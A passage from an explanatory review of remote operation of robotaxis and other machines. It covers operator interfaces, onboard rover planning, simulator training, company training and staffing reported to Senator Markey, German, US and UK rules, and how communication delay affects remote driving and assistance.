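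Pressing a button takes a second or two, so participants probably spent most of the 28 seconds watching the video and deciding what to do. If so, drawing a path added only about five seconds, and setting waypoints about eight. Making the input easier can save a little time, but helping the operator understand the scene could save much more. Participants also became faster over the session, partly because they saw the same six videos three times.

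Nick and colleagues tracked participants' eyes but published no results on where they looked. They also asked participants to rate the relevance of each kind of information from 1 to 7. Every participant gave the front view a 7. The mirrors averaged 5.0, the car's speed 2.6, sensor information 2.4, the map 1.7 and passenger information 1.2. These ratings fit the situations in the videos, none of which required knowing anything about the passengers. Someone deciding whether to send a car on a long detour would probably rate the map and passenger information higher.

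The experiment did not measure how good the participants' plans were. No car moved, so nobody could see whether a path was too close to a parked van. The methods also solve different problems, so an operator needs some way to correct the car's perception and some way to suggest a route. Telling the car that a plastic bag is harmless may be enough for it to continue, but telling it that a pile of boxes is a static object doesn't get it past the boxes.

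A study of 18 beginners is too little evidence for Nick and colleagues' conclusion that designers should drop waypoints as an input method. Participants complained that waypoints were unclear, and Nick and colleagues suggest this was because nobody had told them how many to set or how far apart. Rover planners use waypoints successfully because they know the usual spacing, mark the zones the rover must stay in, and know what AutoNav will do between points. A car's operator might also find waypoints easier if the screen immediately showed the path the car would plan from them.

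In a follow-up, *Designing Remote Assistance Interfaces for Automated Vehicles*, Nick, Lamesic and Deml asked 35 people, most of them students, either to choose a system-generated plan or to draw a path. Choosing appears to have been faster, with an average total time of 17 seconds against 20 for drawing. Workload and usability did not differ. They recommend offering both, with generated plans as the quick option and drawing for cases that need more freedom. This seems sensible, but they leave the quality of people's decisions to future research, and saving about three seconds would not be worthwhile if people approved more bad plans.

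### Building revision into the plan

Nobody can foresee everything that might go wrong, so a plan made from a distance should also specify how it can change. Until October 2023, for example, the Perseverance rover carried out its daily activities at times that people on Earth had fixed in advance. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) explains that software called Onboard Planner has since adjusted the schedule to suit conditions on Mars and the time each activity takes.

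According to JPL (2025), the software reconsiders the schedule only when the rover wakes up or starts a new plan, when an activity fails, stops early, or finishes well before or after its scheduled time, or when a timer runs out. To save computing time, the software doesn't go back and move activities it has already placed, so it may miss a better schedule, but the rover wastes less time waiting. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports that the software has raised the rover's scientific productivity by more than 10%.

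People on Earth still choose what the rover investigates, but they have handed the rover decisions about timing, which depend on conditions that the rover detects first. Wang and colleagues argue that any such system must specify who can approve or cancel an action, and what the robot may do by itself if help comes too late.

The same approach could work for a taxi, although its plan lasts seconds instead of a day. The table uses invented numbers to show what a rover team and a taxi operator might specify.

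| Part of the plan | Rover crossing a sandy stretch | Taxi passing boxes in its lane |
|---|---|---|
| What should happen | Slip stays below 0.2 | The oncoming lane stays empty for ten seconds |
| What would change the plan | Slip rises above 0.4 | A vehicle or cyclist enters that lane |
| What to do then | Stop and send pictures | Wait behind the boxes |
| What the machine may decide | Any path inside the keep-in zone | When to go, or not to go at all |

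Operators should write down the expected result before the machine starts moving. If the rover's slip reaches 0.3, a team that expected 0.1 will look for an explanation. Without a figure set beforehand, the team may decide that 0.3 is normal for sand. The forest fire commander who led his crews to the creek also knew beforehand which report to listen for.

Setting the limits is harder than listing them. A rover that stops at every small slip may lose a day each time while it waits for new instructions. A rover with a very high limit may dig itself in before it stops. A needless stop usually delays a taxi by a few seconds, but on a fast road, stopping can be more dangerous than continuing. The limit should therefore depend on the consequences of stopping in that place. Planners can use records of earlier drives to see how often a given limit would have raised a false alarm.

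### Persisting with a failing plan

People often continue with a plan after the evidence has turned against it. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw asked business students to invest an imaginary company's research money. Some had chosen which division to support in an earlier round, while others were told that a previous manager had chosen it. When the division did badly, students who had chosen it gave it more new money than students who had not.

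Staw's students risked only imaginary money, but people behave similarly when lives are at stake. Judith Orasanu, Lynne Martin and Jeannie Davison (2001), in *Cognitive and Contextual Factors in Aviation Accidents*, examined decision errors from an official review of 37 US airline accidents. The most common error was continuing with the original plan despite signs that it should change. Klein and colleagues noticed the same tendency in fire officers who kept fighting fires they had already lost.

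Accident reports can make continuing with a plan look more foolish than it was, because they leave out the many crews who saw similar warning signs, continued and landed safely. The signs are also often ambiguous, and they may worsen so gradually that no single one seems to justify a change. A rover planner could face this problem if wheel slip rose a little on each drive. Comparing each reading with the original prediction would reveal the trend sooner than comparing it with the previous day's reading.

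No study described here measures whether remote operators persist with a plan more or less than people on the scene. Distance could make persistence worse, because odd readings are easier to explain away. It could also help, since an operator in an office is not in danger and may find it easier to stop and think. The length of the job probably matters too. Someone who has spent 20 minutes guiding a car through roadworks has more reason to continue than someone who has answered one question.

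Staw's experiment suggests one remedy, which is to let someone who did not make the plan decide whether to continue it. Waymo's system may do this by accident, because a car's next request can go to a different operator. But the new operator needs to know what the previous one tried and how it failed. Otherwise, they may have the same first idea and send the car back along the path that just failed.

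## What can simulators teach a remote operator, and what training do the rules require?

An operator who takes over a stuck car after a colleague's advice has failed needs to see quickly that the obvious path won't work. This situation may come up only a few times a year in live work, and a mistake can hurt someone. In a simulator, a trainee can practice it ten times in an afternoon, make mistakes, and see what the car would have hit.

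### What a simulator adds to live work

Simulator training should give operators a stock of situations they can recognise. Klein's fire commanders built theirs over decades, but robotaxi companies can't wait that long. A simulator also lets operators practise handling failures that seldom occur in a live fleet, such as a video feed that freezes halfway through a manoeuvre.

The greatest benefit of simulators may be feedback, which operators need to develop reliable intuition and often don't get in live work. A simulator contains the position of every road user, including those the cameras missed. After a trainee approves a path, the instructor can reveal, for example, that a child was standing behind a van.

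Waymo's trainees practise on playback of real recorded events. A plain recording shows exactly what an operator would see on the job, but the road users in it can't respond to the trainee. If the original operator told the car to wait and the trainee sends it forward, the recording can't show whether a nearby cyclist would have braked. An interactive simulation can show this, but its accuracy depends on how well its programmers understand cyclists. Recordings therefore seem better for learning to recognise a scene, while interactive simulations seem better for learning the consequences of a decision.

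### Does the skill carry over to the real job?

Psychologists use the word "transfer" for the effect of practice in one setting on performance in another. Aviation researchers measure it by the flying time that a ground trainer saves:

transfer effectiveness ratio = (flight hours needed without the trainer − flight hours needed with it) ÷ hours spent in the trainer

Povenmire and Roscoe (1973), in *Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer*, gave groups of student pilots different amounts of time in a simple trainer. They then counted the flight hours each group needed to pass the private licence test.

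| Hours in the trainer | Average hours in the air | Transfer effectiveness ratio | Flight hours saved by each extra trainer hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.4 | – | – |
| 3 | 40.3 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| 7 | 38.6 | 0.97 | 0.43 |
| 11 | 37.9 | 0.68 | 0.18 |

The first three hours in the trainer saved more than three hours of flying. Beyond the seventh hour, each further hour saved only about ten minutes. A company that doubles its simulator hours may therefore gain little if trainees repeat ordinary cases. But the ratio of flying time saved to trainer time is a poor guide for rare failures, because nobody can practise those safely on the live fleet.

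Hays, Jacobs and colleagues (1992), in *Flight Simulator Training Effectiveness*, pooled 26 experiments and found that jet pilots who trained in simulators as well as aircraft generally did better than those who trained only in aircraft. Pradhan, Pollatsek and colleagues studied a task closer to a remote operator's in *Can younger drivers be trained to scan for information that will reduce their risk in roadway traffic scenarios that are hard to identify as hazardous?* (2009). They used a desktop program to teach drivers aged 18 to 21 where a hidden hazard might appear, then tracked their eyes as they drove on real roads. Trained drivers looked at the critical places about 64% of the time, compared with 37% for untrained drivers.

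None of these people supervised a machine remotely. Remote operators should benefit more from simulators than pilots do in one respect, because they work at a desk in front of screens and a trainer can copy that workplace exactly. The street on the screens is harder to copy, and so is the ADS, whose typical mistakes the operator has to learn.

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether simulator training makes remote assistants better at handling live requests. There is hardly any scientific literature even on what abilities a remote driver needs. One of the five parts of BASt's 2025 research agenda covers operators' fitness, competence and staffing. Remote ship crews and remote airport tower controllers also train on simulators, but few studies follow them into live work.

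The companies could fill this gap cheaply. They already log their operators' sessions, and Waymo measures whether answers were correct. A company could give a randomly chosen half of its recruits an extra week in the simulator. Reviewers who don't know which recruits got the extra week could then grade each recruit's first thousand live answers.

### Choosing what to practise

A fleet's own records are the obvious source of training cases, but they leave out dangers that people have so far prevented. If a marshal knows that drivers always take one roundabout the wrong way after a concert, and stands there to stop them, no crash enters the data. Medojevic, Bogg and colleagues (2026) sought training cases from marshals instead in *Human-Centred Classification of Remote Operation Intervention Scenarios for Automated Vehicles*.

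The Coventry University team interviewed 13 people at the National Exhibition Centre in Birmingham, where a driverless shuttle bus was due to run. The participants were traffic safety staff, bus drivers, event managers and marshals, each with three to nine years' experience of the site. In two sessions of about an hour, they described awkward events, wrote them on sticky notes and placed the notes on a map of the route. This produced 105 scenarios with four sources of trouble:

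- Animals, such as an unattended horse standing in the road.
- Objects, such as carpet rolls or a barrier that the wind drags along.
- Other road users, such as a forklift on the wrong side of the road.
- Local control, when the site's own staff close routes, reverse the flow of traffic or send vehicles through car parks.

Medojevic and colleagues then identified what could make each scenario hard for the vehicle, whether perceiving something, manoeuvring around it or deciding on a route. Level 1 scenarios pose one of these challenges, Level 2 scenarios pose two and Level 3 scenarios pose all three.

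| Challenge to the vehicle | Scenarios | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Perception only | 7 | 1 |
| Manoeuvre only | 4 | 1 |
| Decision only | 7 | 1 |
| Perception and manoeuvre | 42 | 2 |
| Perception and decision | 15 | 2 |
| Manoeuvre and decision | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 28 | 3 |

Only 18 of the 105 scenarios pose a single challenge, so a course that drills one skill at a time would miss most of the situations the site's staff expect. Of the 105, 92 involve perception and 52 involve route decisions.

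But the levels describe what is difficult for the vehicle, which can be quite different from what is difficult for an operator. A person recognises a horse at once, for example, even if the vehicle does not. The seven decision-only scenarios, which came from the site's control room, count as Level 1, but an operator cannot learn from video that a royal visit has suspended all transport, so somebody has to phone them. A deer that jumps a fence in front of the bus is also a poor exercise in remote assistance, because the incident will be over before the operator sees it. The useful training for that case is in what to do afterwards.

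Medojevic and colleagues accept that neither the vehicle nor the operator will be able to resolve some scenarios. Trainees should practise a few of these so that they learn to stop trying and send someone out. The study doesn't report how often each scenario occurs, and it leaves training programmes to future research. It covers one unusual site, and the team did not formally check whether more interviews would have revealed more scenarios. A company could start from the list and give most training time to scenarios in which the operator's response changes the outcome and which are either fairly common or very dangerous.

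The scenarios are "functional", meaning they describe events in ordinary words. One describes, roughly, a stag running out of the woods onto a straight two-way road with a 15 mph limit. A programmer can turn this description into dozens of different exercises by setting a range for each detail, such as the stag's distance and the amount of daylight, and picking new values for every run.

### Learning the simulator instead of the job

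That variety matters because trainees also learn what to expect from the simulator. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with emergencies they had practised many times. When an emergency was presented as it had been in training, the pilots responded well and in much the same way. When it came unexpectedly, they had more trouble, and their responses varied far more.

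Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues tested a remedy on 20 pilots in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018). Half trained with varied, unpredictable problems and half with predictable ones, and the first group coped better with a later surprise. The sample was small, but the result fits the earlier one.

A remote operator could learn the wrong lessons from a simulator. Instructors probably put a problem in every exercise to save time, so trainees could come to expect one every time. If the correct response to cones is always to go left, trainees may stop looking at the cones. The simulated ADS may also be older than the version on the road, so trainees learn to expect mistakes the real cars no longer make. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, gives its operators further training when their tools change or the service area grows, which addresses part of the problem.

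Instructors can include scenes where nothing is wrong and scenes where the right answer is to wait. They can also reserve some scenarios for tests. Otherwise, operators may score well just by remembering them. The best test cases are probably live requests from the past month, because nobody has had time to build a lesson around them.

### What the companies do

In their letters to Markey, all seven companies described their training to some extent, and five gave enough detail for a comparison.

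| Company | Driving licence | Preparation for live work | Typical shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | US, with five years' driving history | Courses, shadowing, assisted practice and skill assessments | 12 hours |
| May Mobility | US | Several days of intensive training, simulations, then supervised work with vehicles on private and public roads | 7 hours 45 minutes |
| Motional | US, with a few exceptions for disability | About 60 days of classes, closed-course practice and supervised work | Not given |
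| Tesla | US, held for three years | Classes, time behind the wheel and simulated test cases | 7.5 hours of active work |
| Waymo | US or Philippine | Lectures, shadowing, recorded events, supervised live work and a test for each type of request | About 9 hours |

May Mobility gives its operators a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work, while Aurora's specialists work 12-hour days or nights for three or four days in a row, with breaks away from the desk. The letters contain no evidence about which arrangement produces better answers. Aurora's specialists may also get fewer requests for help, which would make a long shift easier but duller.

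May Mobility has the clearest system for learning from mistakes. Its managers search the records for sessions that an operator could have handled better, turn each one into a simulation and go through it with the operator. But this search will miss wrong answers that happened to do no harm.

Waymo's team leads review a sample of events and coach their staff every month. Waymo takes operators off live requests as soon as they make a mistake, and retrains them before they return. This protects passengers from a confused operator, but operators who expect to lose their certification may be slower to admit an error nobody noticed. Aurora promises not to punish anyone who reports fatigue or a safety concern.

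Waymo grades its operators on handling time as well as correctness, and Motional measures the time taken to resolve a request. Speed matters because a stopped car blocks a road. But grading operators on speed gives them a reason to skip checking behind the car, which drivers in Mutzenich's experiment already rarely did.

None of the seven companies gave Markey results to show that its training improves live decisions.

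### Half of Waymo's operators are in the Philippines

About 70 Waymo remote operators are on duty worldwide at any time. Half of the workforce is in Arizona and Michigan, and half is in two cities in the Philippines, where operators need a Philippine driving licence rather than an American one. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that Waymo is the only one of the seven companies that uses overseas staff. Democrats have objected to this practice, and Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that the Republican congressman Buddy Carter has too.

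Markey's office argues that people who influence cars on American roads should have passed an American driving test, because traffic rules differ between countries. It also worries that foreign data protection laws may apply to the work. Distance also adds some delay, which the next section covers.

McNamara replied that Waymo trains its Philippine staff in local American road rules, checks their licences and driving records, tests their English and retrains every operator twice a year. A senior team based entirely in the United States handles collisions and other complex emergencies. Having centres on two continents helps Waymo staff the night hours, and one centre can take over if another fails. In 2025, the testing company TÜV SÜD audited the programme at Waymo's request and spent several days at one of the centres.

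An American licence is weaker evidence of competence than Markey's office suggests. The test shows that someone can handle a car and knows one state's rules, but the job is to judge video from several states. Interiano gave a more practical reason for Aurora's requirement, that it lets the company check applicants' driving records, but Waymo can do that in the Philippines too.

Even so, people who grow up with a country's traffic learn things that no course lists. American drivers, for example, have spent years stopping for school buses, which many countries don't require. Markey's office asks whether the operator who gave a Waymo car wrong information about a school bus held a US licence. The incident would support the office's case only if the operator had no US licence and someone with one would have answered correctly. A licensed driver might also have answered wrongly, because someone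 who knows the rule can still misread a stop sign on a screen.

The TÜV SÜD audit confirmed that Waymo follows an industry consortium's code of best practice, but auditors can verify that training takes place without learning whether it works. Waymo could answer much of the criticism by using figures it already collects to publish error rates for its American and Philippine operators on the same types of request.

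### Germany's rules for remote drivers

The Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025) sets unusually detailed rules for remote drivers. It took effect on 1 December 2025 and expires after five years. The law firm CMS describes it as a trial in *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*. The regulation covers only remote driving, so a German counterpart of Waymo's operators would come under other rules.

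A remote driver in Germany must be at least 21, have held a European licence for that class of vehicle for three years without a break, and meet the medical standard for people who carry passengers. A repeat or serious offender with more than three penalty points cannot qualify. Both the driver and the workstation must be in Germany, so Waymo's staffing model would be illegal for remote driving there.

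The company that runs the vehicle must employ its remote drivers and train them in 11 subjects. These include the causes and effects of delay, faults in the video link, motion sickness, handing over control, and driving in different light, weather and traffic. The ordinance sets no minimum number of training hours and requires no separate state examination. The company must check its drivers' skills regularly by accompanying them, reviewing recordings or testing them in a simulator. Since any one of these methods is enough, a company could do all its checks in the simulator, although nobody has shown that good performance there predicts good remote driving.

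In its response to the draft regulation, *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf einer Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften* (2024), the logistics industry association DSLV objected that hauliers and car rental firms have no training centres or instructors of their own. The final version still makes these firms responsible for training. This makes responsibility clear, but the firm that decides whether a driver is ready also needs that driver to start work.

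The workstation rules require equipment that gives the remote driver some of the sight, sound and feel of being in the vehicle. The driver must have a forward view at least 210 degrees wide and sound from around the vehicle that nobody can switch off, and the controls must help the driver feel braking pressure and steering resistance. To limit workload, a person may drive only one vehicle at a time and must observe the normal driving and rest periods. The driver takes a breath test before work. The workstation then monitors the driver's attention, and if the driver ignores its warnings, the vehicle brings itself to a minimal risk condition.

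GDV, the German insurers' association, complained that the 2024 draft ordinance set few requirements for ergonomics and the design of displays and controls, and mostly carried over requirements from ordinary driving. The criticism still partly applies to the final ordinance, which, for instance, requires a workstation that supports focused and safe work but does not define one.

The ordinance also requires each company to pay for an independent study of how remote driving affects road safety and the drivers themselves. Final reports are due three years after a vehicle's registration, so the first can't be due before the end of 2028. They may provide the evidence about training that regulators lacked when they wrote the current rules.

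Germany's 2022 regulations required people who assist driverless vehicles without driving them to have an engineering degree or a comparable technical qualification. That may help someone diagnose a faulty sensor, but it seems less useful for deciding whether a lorry driver is about to move some boxes.

### American and British rules

California's autonomous vehicle regulations set licensing, permit and training requirements for both remote drivers and remote assistants, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations* (2026) gives their adoption date as 28 April 2026. The state can also limit a company's fleet size, area or speed when public safety requires it. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* bars vehicles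 from driving themselves on public roads except as the state's vehicle code and these regulations allow.

In a March 2026 report, Senator Edward J. Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance. However, one company, Zoox, must meet training and reporting requirements under an exemption from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, that expressly permits remote assistance. That same month, Markey's office announced a bill on operators' location, qualifications and communication delay, and asked NHTSA to investigate the industry, but the announcement is not binding (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

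Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a licence for companies that run vehicles with nobody in charge on board, but leaves the detailed requirements to later regulations. As of June 2025, the government planned to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027. The British Standards Institution published voluntary guidance on the human side of remote operation in 2024. In 2023, the Law Commission of England and Wales advised the government to ban people abroad from remotely driving vehicles in Britain.

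### Ships and drones

The international convention on seafarers' training and certificates covers only people serving on board ships, so the country where a ship is registered has to decide what someone doing a similar job from a shore centre needs to know. The International Maritime Organization has been writing a code for autonomous ships to deal with this and other gaps. In June 2025 it planned a voluntary version for May 2026 and a mandatory one by July 2030, to take effect in January 2032. Until then, shore-based operators would have no binding international standard to meet.

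American rules for small commercial drones, known as Part 107, have been in force since 2016. A pilot must be at least 16, pass a written test but not a flying test, and take refresher training every two years. Without a waiver, the pilot must keep the drone in sight and fly only one at a time, so these rules are a poor fit for supervising a delivery fleet remotely. In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed separate rules, Part 108, for flights beyond the operator's sight. The proposal would drop the individual pilot's certificate for such flights and make the company responsible for training its staff.

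## What do delay and lost connection do to a decision?

Even well-trained remote operators see events on the street after a delay, and the street can change again while their commands travel to the vehicle. Engineers call both delays latency.

### Where the time goes

The table divides one exchange between a vehicle and an operator into seven stages. The times are invented but plausible for a good mobile connection.

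| Stage | Remote driving | Remote assistance |
|---|---|---|
| The camera captures the scene | 20 ms | 20 ms |
| The vehicle's computer compresses the video | 30 ms | 30 ms |
| The network carries the video to the operator | 80 ms | 80 ms |
| The operator's computer unpacks and displays it | 30 ms | 30 ms |
| The operator understands the scene and responds | 1,000 ms | 10,000 ms |
| The network carries the response back | 50 ms | 50 ms |
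| The vehicle starts to carry it out | 40 ms | 40 ms |
| Total | 1,250 ms | 10,250 ms |

The equipment and the network account for 250 milliseconds of delay in both columns. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h covers about 3.5 metres in that time. In the ten seconds the operator takes to give advice, it would cover about 139 metres. A vehicle that requests advice has often stopped, but the traffic around it is still moving, and a cyclist riding at 20 km/h travels 56 metres in ten seconds.

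Halving the 250-millisecond delay would shorten the exchange by only about 1% for remote assistance, where advice becomes outdated mainly during the seconds a person spends on it. It would help a remote driver much more, because someone who steers continuously needs to see the effect of one correction before making the next.

Published delays are hard to compare because they cover different stages. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) points out that a common measure, "glass-to-glass" latency, covers the time from the camera to the operator's screen but not the time a command takes to move the vehicle. The network may also cause less of the delay than people expect. In *Driving Through the Network*, Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026) measured 413 milliseconds between a steering input and its effect on their simulator's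 screen, with no added network delay.

### Why continuous control becomes unstable

Suppose a remotely driven car drifts to the right. The operator steers left, sees no change because the video is delayed, and steers further left. By the time the video shows the first correction, the car is already crossing to the other side of the lane. The operator then steers right, again too far.

A simple equation shows when these swings die out and when they grow:

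rate of sideways movement now = −k × (distance from the lane's centre, as it was τ seconds ago)

Here τ is the total delay in seconds, and k is how strongly the operator corrects. If k × τ is below about 0.37, the car returns smoothly to the centre. Between 0.37 and 1.57, it overshoots but eventually settles. Above 1.57, each swing is larger than the last. If k is 3, the car would overshoot a little with a delay of 0.2 seconds (3 × 0.2 = 0.6), but the operator would lose control with a delay of 0.6 seconds (3 × 0.6 = 1.8).

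Real cars and drivers are more complicated, but the equation suggests that the operator can stay in control by correcting more gently or driving more slowly. A slower car moves sideways less for the same turn of the wheel.

A third way is to move a little, wait for the picture and move again, as Sheridan and Ferrell described for a robot arm on the Moon. In their experiments of the 1960s, people working a remote manipulator with delays of up to about three seconds adopted this move-and-wait strategy without being told to. The number of movements depended on the difficulty of the task rather than the length of the delay, so the total time was roughly predictable:

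time with delay ≈ time without delay + (number of waits × round-trip delay)

A signal takes about 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back. A task there that would take 20 seconds without delay takes about 41 seconds if the operator has to wait for a signal's round trip eight times (20 + 8 × 2.6).

Move-and-wait keeps control stable but takes more time, and it works only if the machine can safely stop and nothing important moves during the wait. It suits work around rocks on the Moon, which stay still. It doesn't suit a car on a fast road, which can't stop after every correction, or driving near pedestrians, who may move before the operator's picture updates.

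### How much delay can a remote driver handle?

Neumeier's *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday's Traffic Scenarios* (2023) describes a simulator experiment that he and his colleagues published in 2019. Twenty-eight licensed drivers steered around traffic cones, followed a winding road and parked between two vehicles. The researchers added a round-trip delay of 0, 300 or 600 milliseconds, split equally between the two directions, to the simulator's own delay of 67 milliseconds.

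| Median result | No added delay | 300 ms round trip | 600 ms round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed around the cones | 20.1 km/h | 17.9 km/h | 14.9 km/h |
| Speed on the winding road | 38.3 km/h | 34.6 km/h | 31.4 km/h |
| Speed while parking | 4.3 km/h | 4.6 km/h | 4.0 km/h |
| Overall workload score | 4.5 | 7.5 | 13.0 |

With the longest delay, participants drove more slowly on both roads, weaved more and left their lane more often around the cones. Even the shorter delay slowed them around the cones. It made no clear difference to parking, probably because a car moving at walking pace gives the driver time to wait for the picture.

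Neumeier concludes that a round trip below 300 milliseconds is good enough for skilled, trained operators. This is partly a guess, because participants needed a driving licence but no training as remote operators. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites the 2019 paper as evidence that a latency of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and then lists the companies' one-way delays. But the paper's 300-millisecond condition had a 600-millisecond round trip, so anyone comparing the companies with the experiment must first add the delays in both directions.

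Two newer experiments also found that drivers compensate for delay, but that doing so has drawbacks. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), ten people steered a simulated robot by joystick with delays from 0 to 500 milliseconds. Speed and accuracy first dropped significantly between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Brain activity associated with mental effort changed at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 milliseconds, so people may be working harder before their driving gets measurably worse.

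Chen and colleagues suggest 400 milliseconds as the maximum delay, because they found no significant further change in speed or brain activity between 400 and 500. That is a poor basis for a safety limit. Performance had already suffered at 400 milliseconds, and with ten participants a real difference could easily go undetected.

Trautmannsheimer and colleagues tested delay and poor video together. Twenty-five people, aged 20 to 38, drove past hazards such as a rolling box, roadworks and passengers getting off a bus. They changed steering direction more often with 300 milliseconds of added delay than with 100. The estimated crash rate was 2.3 times as high with the longer delay, but crashes were so rare that the true effect could be anything from a 30% fall to more than a sevenfold rise.

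Average speed hardly changed with the extra delay, but the experiment only compared a long delay with longer ones. Even the best condition had a delay of 413 milliseconds, well above Neumeier's limit. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues also recommend monitoring operators' heartbeats for early signs of overload. Their results are an uncertain basis for this, because their table shows the gaps between heartbeats growing as the heart rate rises, which is impossible if both figures describe the same heartbeats.

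### Changing delay and failing video

The delay on a mobile network keeps changing, so an operator can't simply get used to it. Neumeier varied the one-way delay between 0 and 250 milliseconds on one drive, and could not confirm earlier findings that varying delay is worse than constant delay. But that drive used a different road from the others. Its delay also changed only between stretches of road, whereas the delay on a real connection can change several times during one bend.

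A system can make the delay constant by holding back the frames that arrive early. The operator can then anticipate the delay, but sees every frame about as late as the slowest one.

A weak connection also forces a choice between late video and poor video. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues found that with 300 milliseconds of added delay, participants drove within 2 km/h of their best-case speed when the video had 2,000 kilobits per second. At 500 kilobits per second, the researchers could not show that participants stayed within that margin. A company might therefore do better to preserve video quality than to compress the video heavily to cut the delay by a few milliseconds.

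The video quality an operator needs also depends on the scene. Neumeier analysed 70 people's online ratings of compressed video clips of real driving. For eight of the ten scenes, he estimated that between 280 and 832 kilobits per second would be enough for remote driving. For the other two, which combined rain with darkness or twilight, participants didn't trust themselves to drive with any version they saw. Although they judged clips rather than driving, the result suggests that a connection that is good enough in daylight may not be adequate on a wet night.

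### A robot arm that can wait

In *Human-Robot Interface for Teleoperated Robotized Planetary Sample Collection and Assembly*, Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues (2023) tested much longer delays on a task that allows pauses. An experienced operator used a robot arm to pick up a metal block and fit it into a slot with a tolerance of two millimetres. The operator could not see the arm directly but could feel the forces on it through a hand controller. The operator made 20 attempts under each condition.

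| Condition | Picked up the block | Fitted it into the slot |
|---|---|---|
| No delay, no force feedback | 85% | 40% |
| No delay, with force feedback | 95% | 90% |
| 1-second round trip, with force feedback | 95% | 90% |
| 2-second round trip, with force feedback | 95% | 65% |

A one-second round-trip delay made no difference, although it is longer than the delays that disturbed Neumeier's drivers. Unlike a car in traffic, the arm could stop at any point. With a two-second delay, assembly success fell from 90% to 65%, but operators picked up the block as reliably as before. Fitting the block depends on feeling the walls of the slot, and a person who feels a collision two seconds late may have kept pushing.

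The fall was five attempts out of 20 by one person, so it could be due to chance. Removing the sense of touch reduced performance more than a two-second delay did. For some tasks, sending the operator another kind of information may be better than paying for a faster connection.

### The delays that companies reported in 2026

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected these one-way delays from the companies:

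| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms to it | Not reported |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not reported |
| Waymo, American centres | 150 ms | Not reported |
| Waymo, Philippine centres | 250 ms | Not reported |
| Zoox | Not reported | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not reported | Not reported |

Motional's delay figures differ by direction, probably because video contains far more data than an instruction. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) reports a similar imbalance on a real wireless link, with delays of about 100 milliseconds to the vehicle and 300 back.

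Waymo's figures are medians, so half of its transmissions take longer. Waymo compares the speed of its connection to the blink of an eye, which is fair for the transmission but not for the time it takes to get an answer. Markey had asked for the average and worst-case time from a vehicle's request until a person begins to respond. McNamara replied only that a complete answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average. For remote assistance, the distribution of these response times matters more than any figure in the table.

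Waymo and Markey's office also disagree about overseas staff. McNamara argued that distance matters much less than the route through the network, since Waymo's American centres are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same delay. Markey's office replied that the delay to the Philippines is two-thirds higher. Distance does set a minimum delay, because light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond and takes at least 55 milliseconds to cover the 11,000 km from California to Manila.

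Placing operators in the Philippines rather than the United States adds too little delay to matter for most advice. If an operator takes five seconds to answer, the answer reaches the car 5.3 seconds after the camera captured the scene if the operator is in the United States, and 5.5 seconds after if the operator is in the Philippines. A cyclist riding at 20 km/h covers about 29 metres in the first case and 31 in the second. An operator who thinks for one second longer adds five times as much delay as the 0.2-second difference between the two locations.

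According to Markey's office, no research or federal standard has identified the latency at which remote assistance becomes dangerous. A single limit in milliseconds would be hard to justify, because the danger depends on how fast the scene is changing and whether the vehicle checks the advice. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* instead requires companies with driverless vehicles to state their average and maximum latencies and describe how they tested that operations are safe despite the delay. The rule would be more useful if it also made companies report how long their operators take to answer.

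### Helping the operator see the present

A predictive display makes up for some of the delay by showing where the machine should be now. The computer starts from the machine's last reported position, adds the effect of commands that the picture doesn't show yet, and draws an outline of the machine at the predicted position. The operator sees the predicted effect of a steering movement immediately and is less tempted to repeat it. Pagliara and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an astronaut on the International Space Station used such predictions to guide a robot on Earth through a very precise insertion task.

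The prediction is only as accurate as the computer's model. If a wheel slips on ice, the outline continues along the road while the car slides. Other people are even harder to predict, so an operator may steer the outline through a gap that a cyclist has just entered. The display should clearly distinguish video from calculation.

The vehicle can time-stamp each video frame when it is captured, so that the screen can show the operator how old the frame is. This requires the clocks at both ends to agree, and it gives the operator another number to monitor. However, in the simulator study *Operating in the Unknown* (2025), participants who noticed a change in delay without being told about it seemed more frustrated.

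Operators can also drive more slowly when the delay grows. Neumeier developed software that recommends a speed based on the current latency, the braking distance, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the bends in the road. The braking part can be worked out from a standard formula:

stopping distance = speed × (reaction time + delay) + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

A driver in the car who reacts in one second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 30 metres to stop from 50 km/h. To stop in the same distance, a remote driver has to slow to about 44 km/h with a delay of 0.4 seconds, or about 38 km/h with a delay of one second. Slower driving holds up traffic, and it helps only if the software detects the delay before an emergency.

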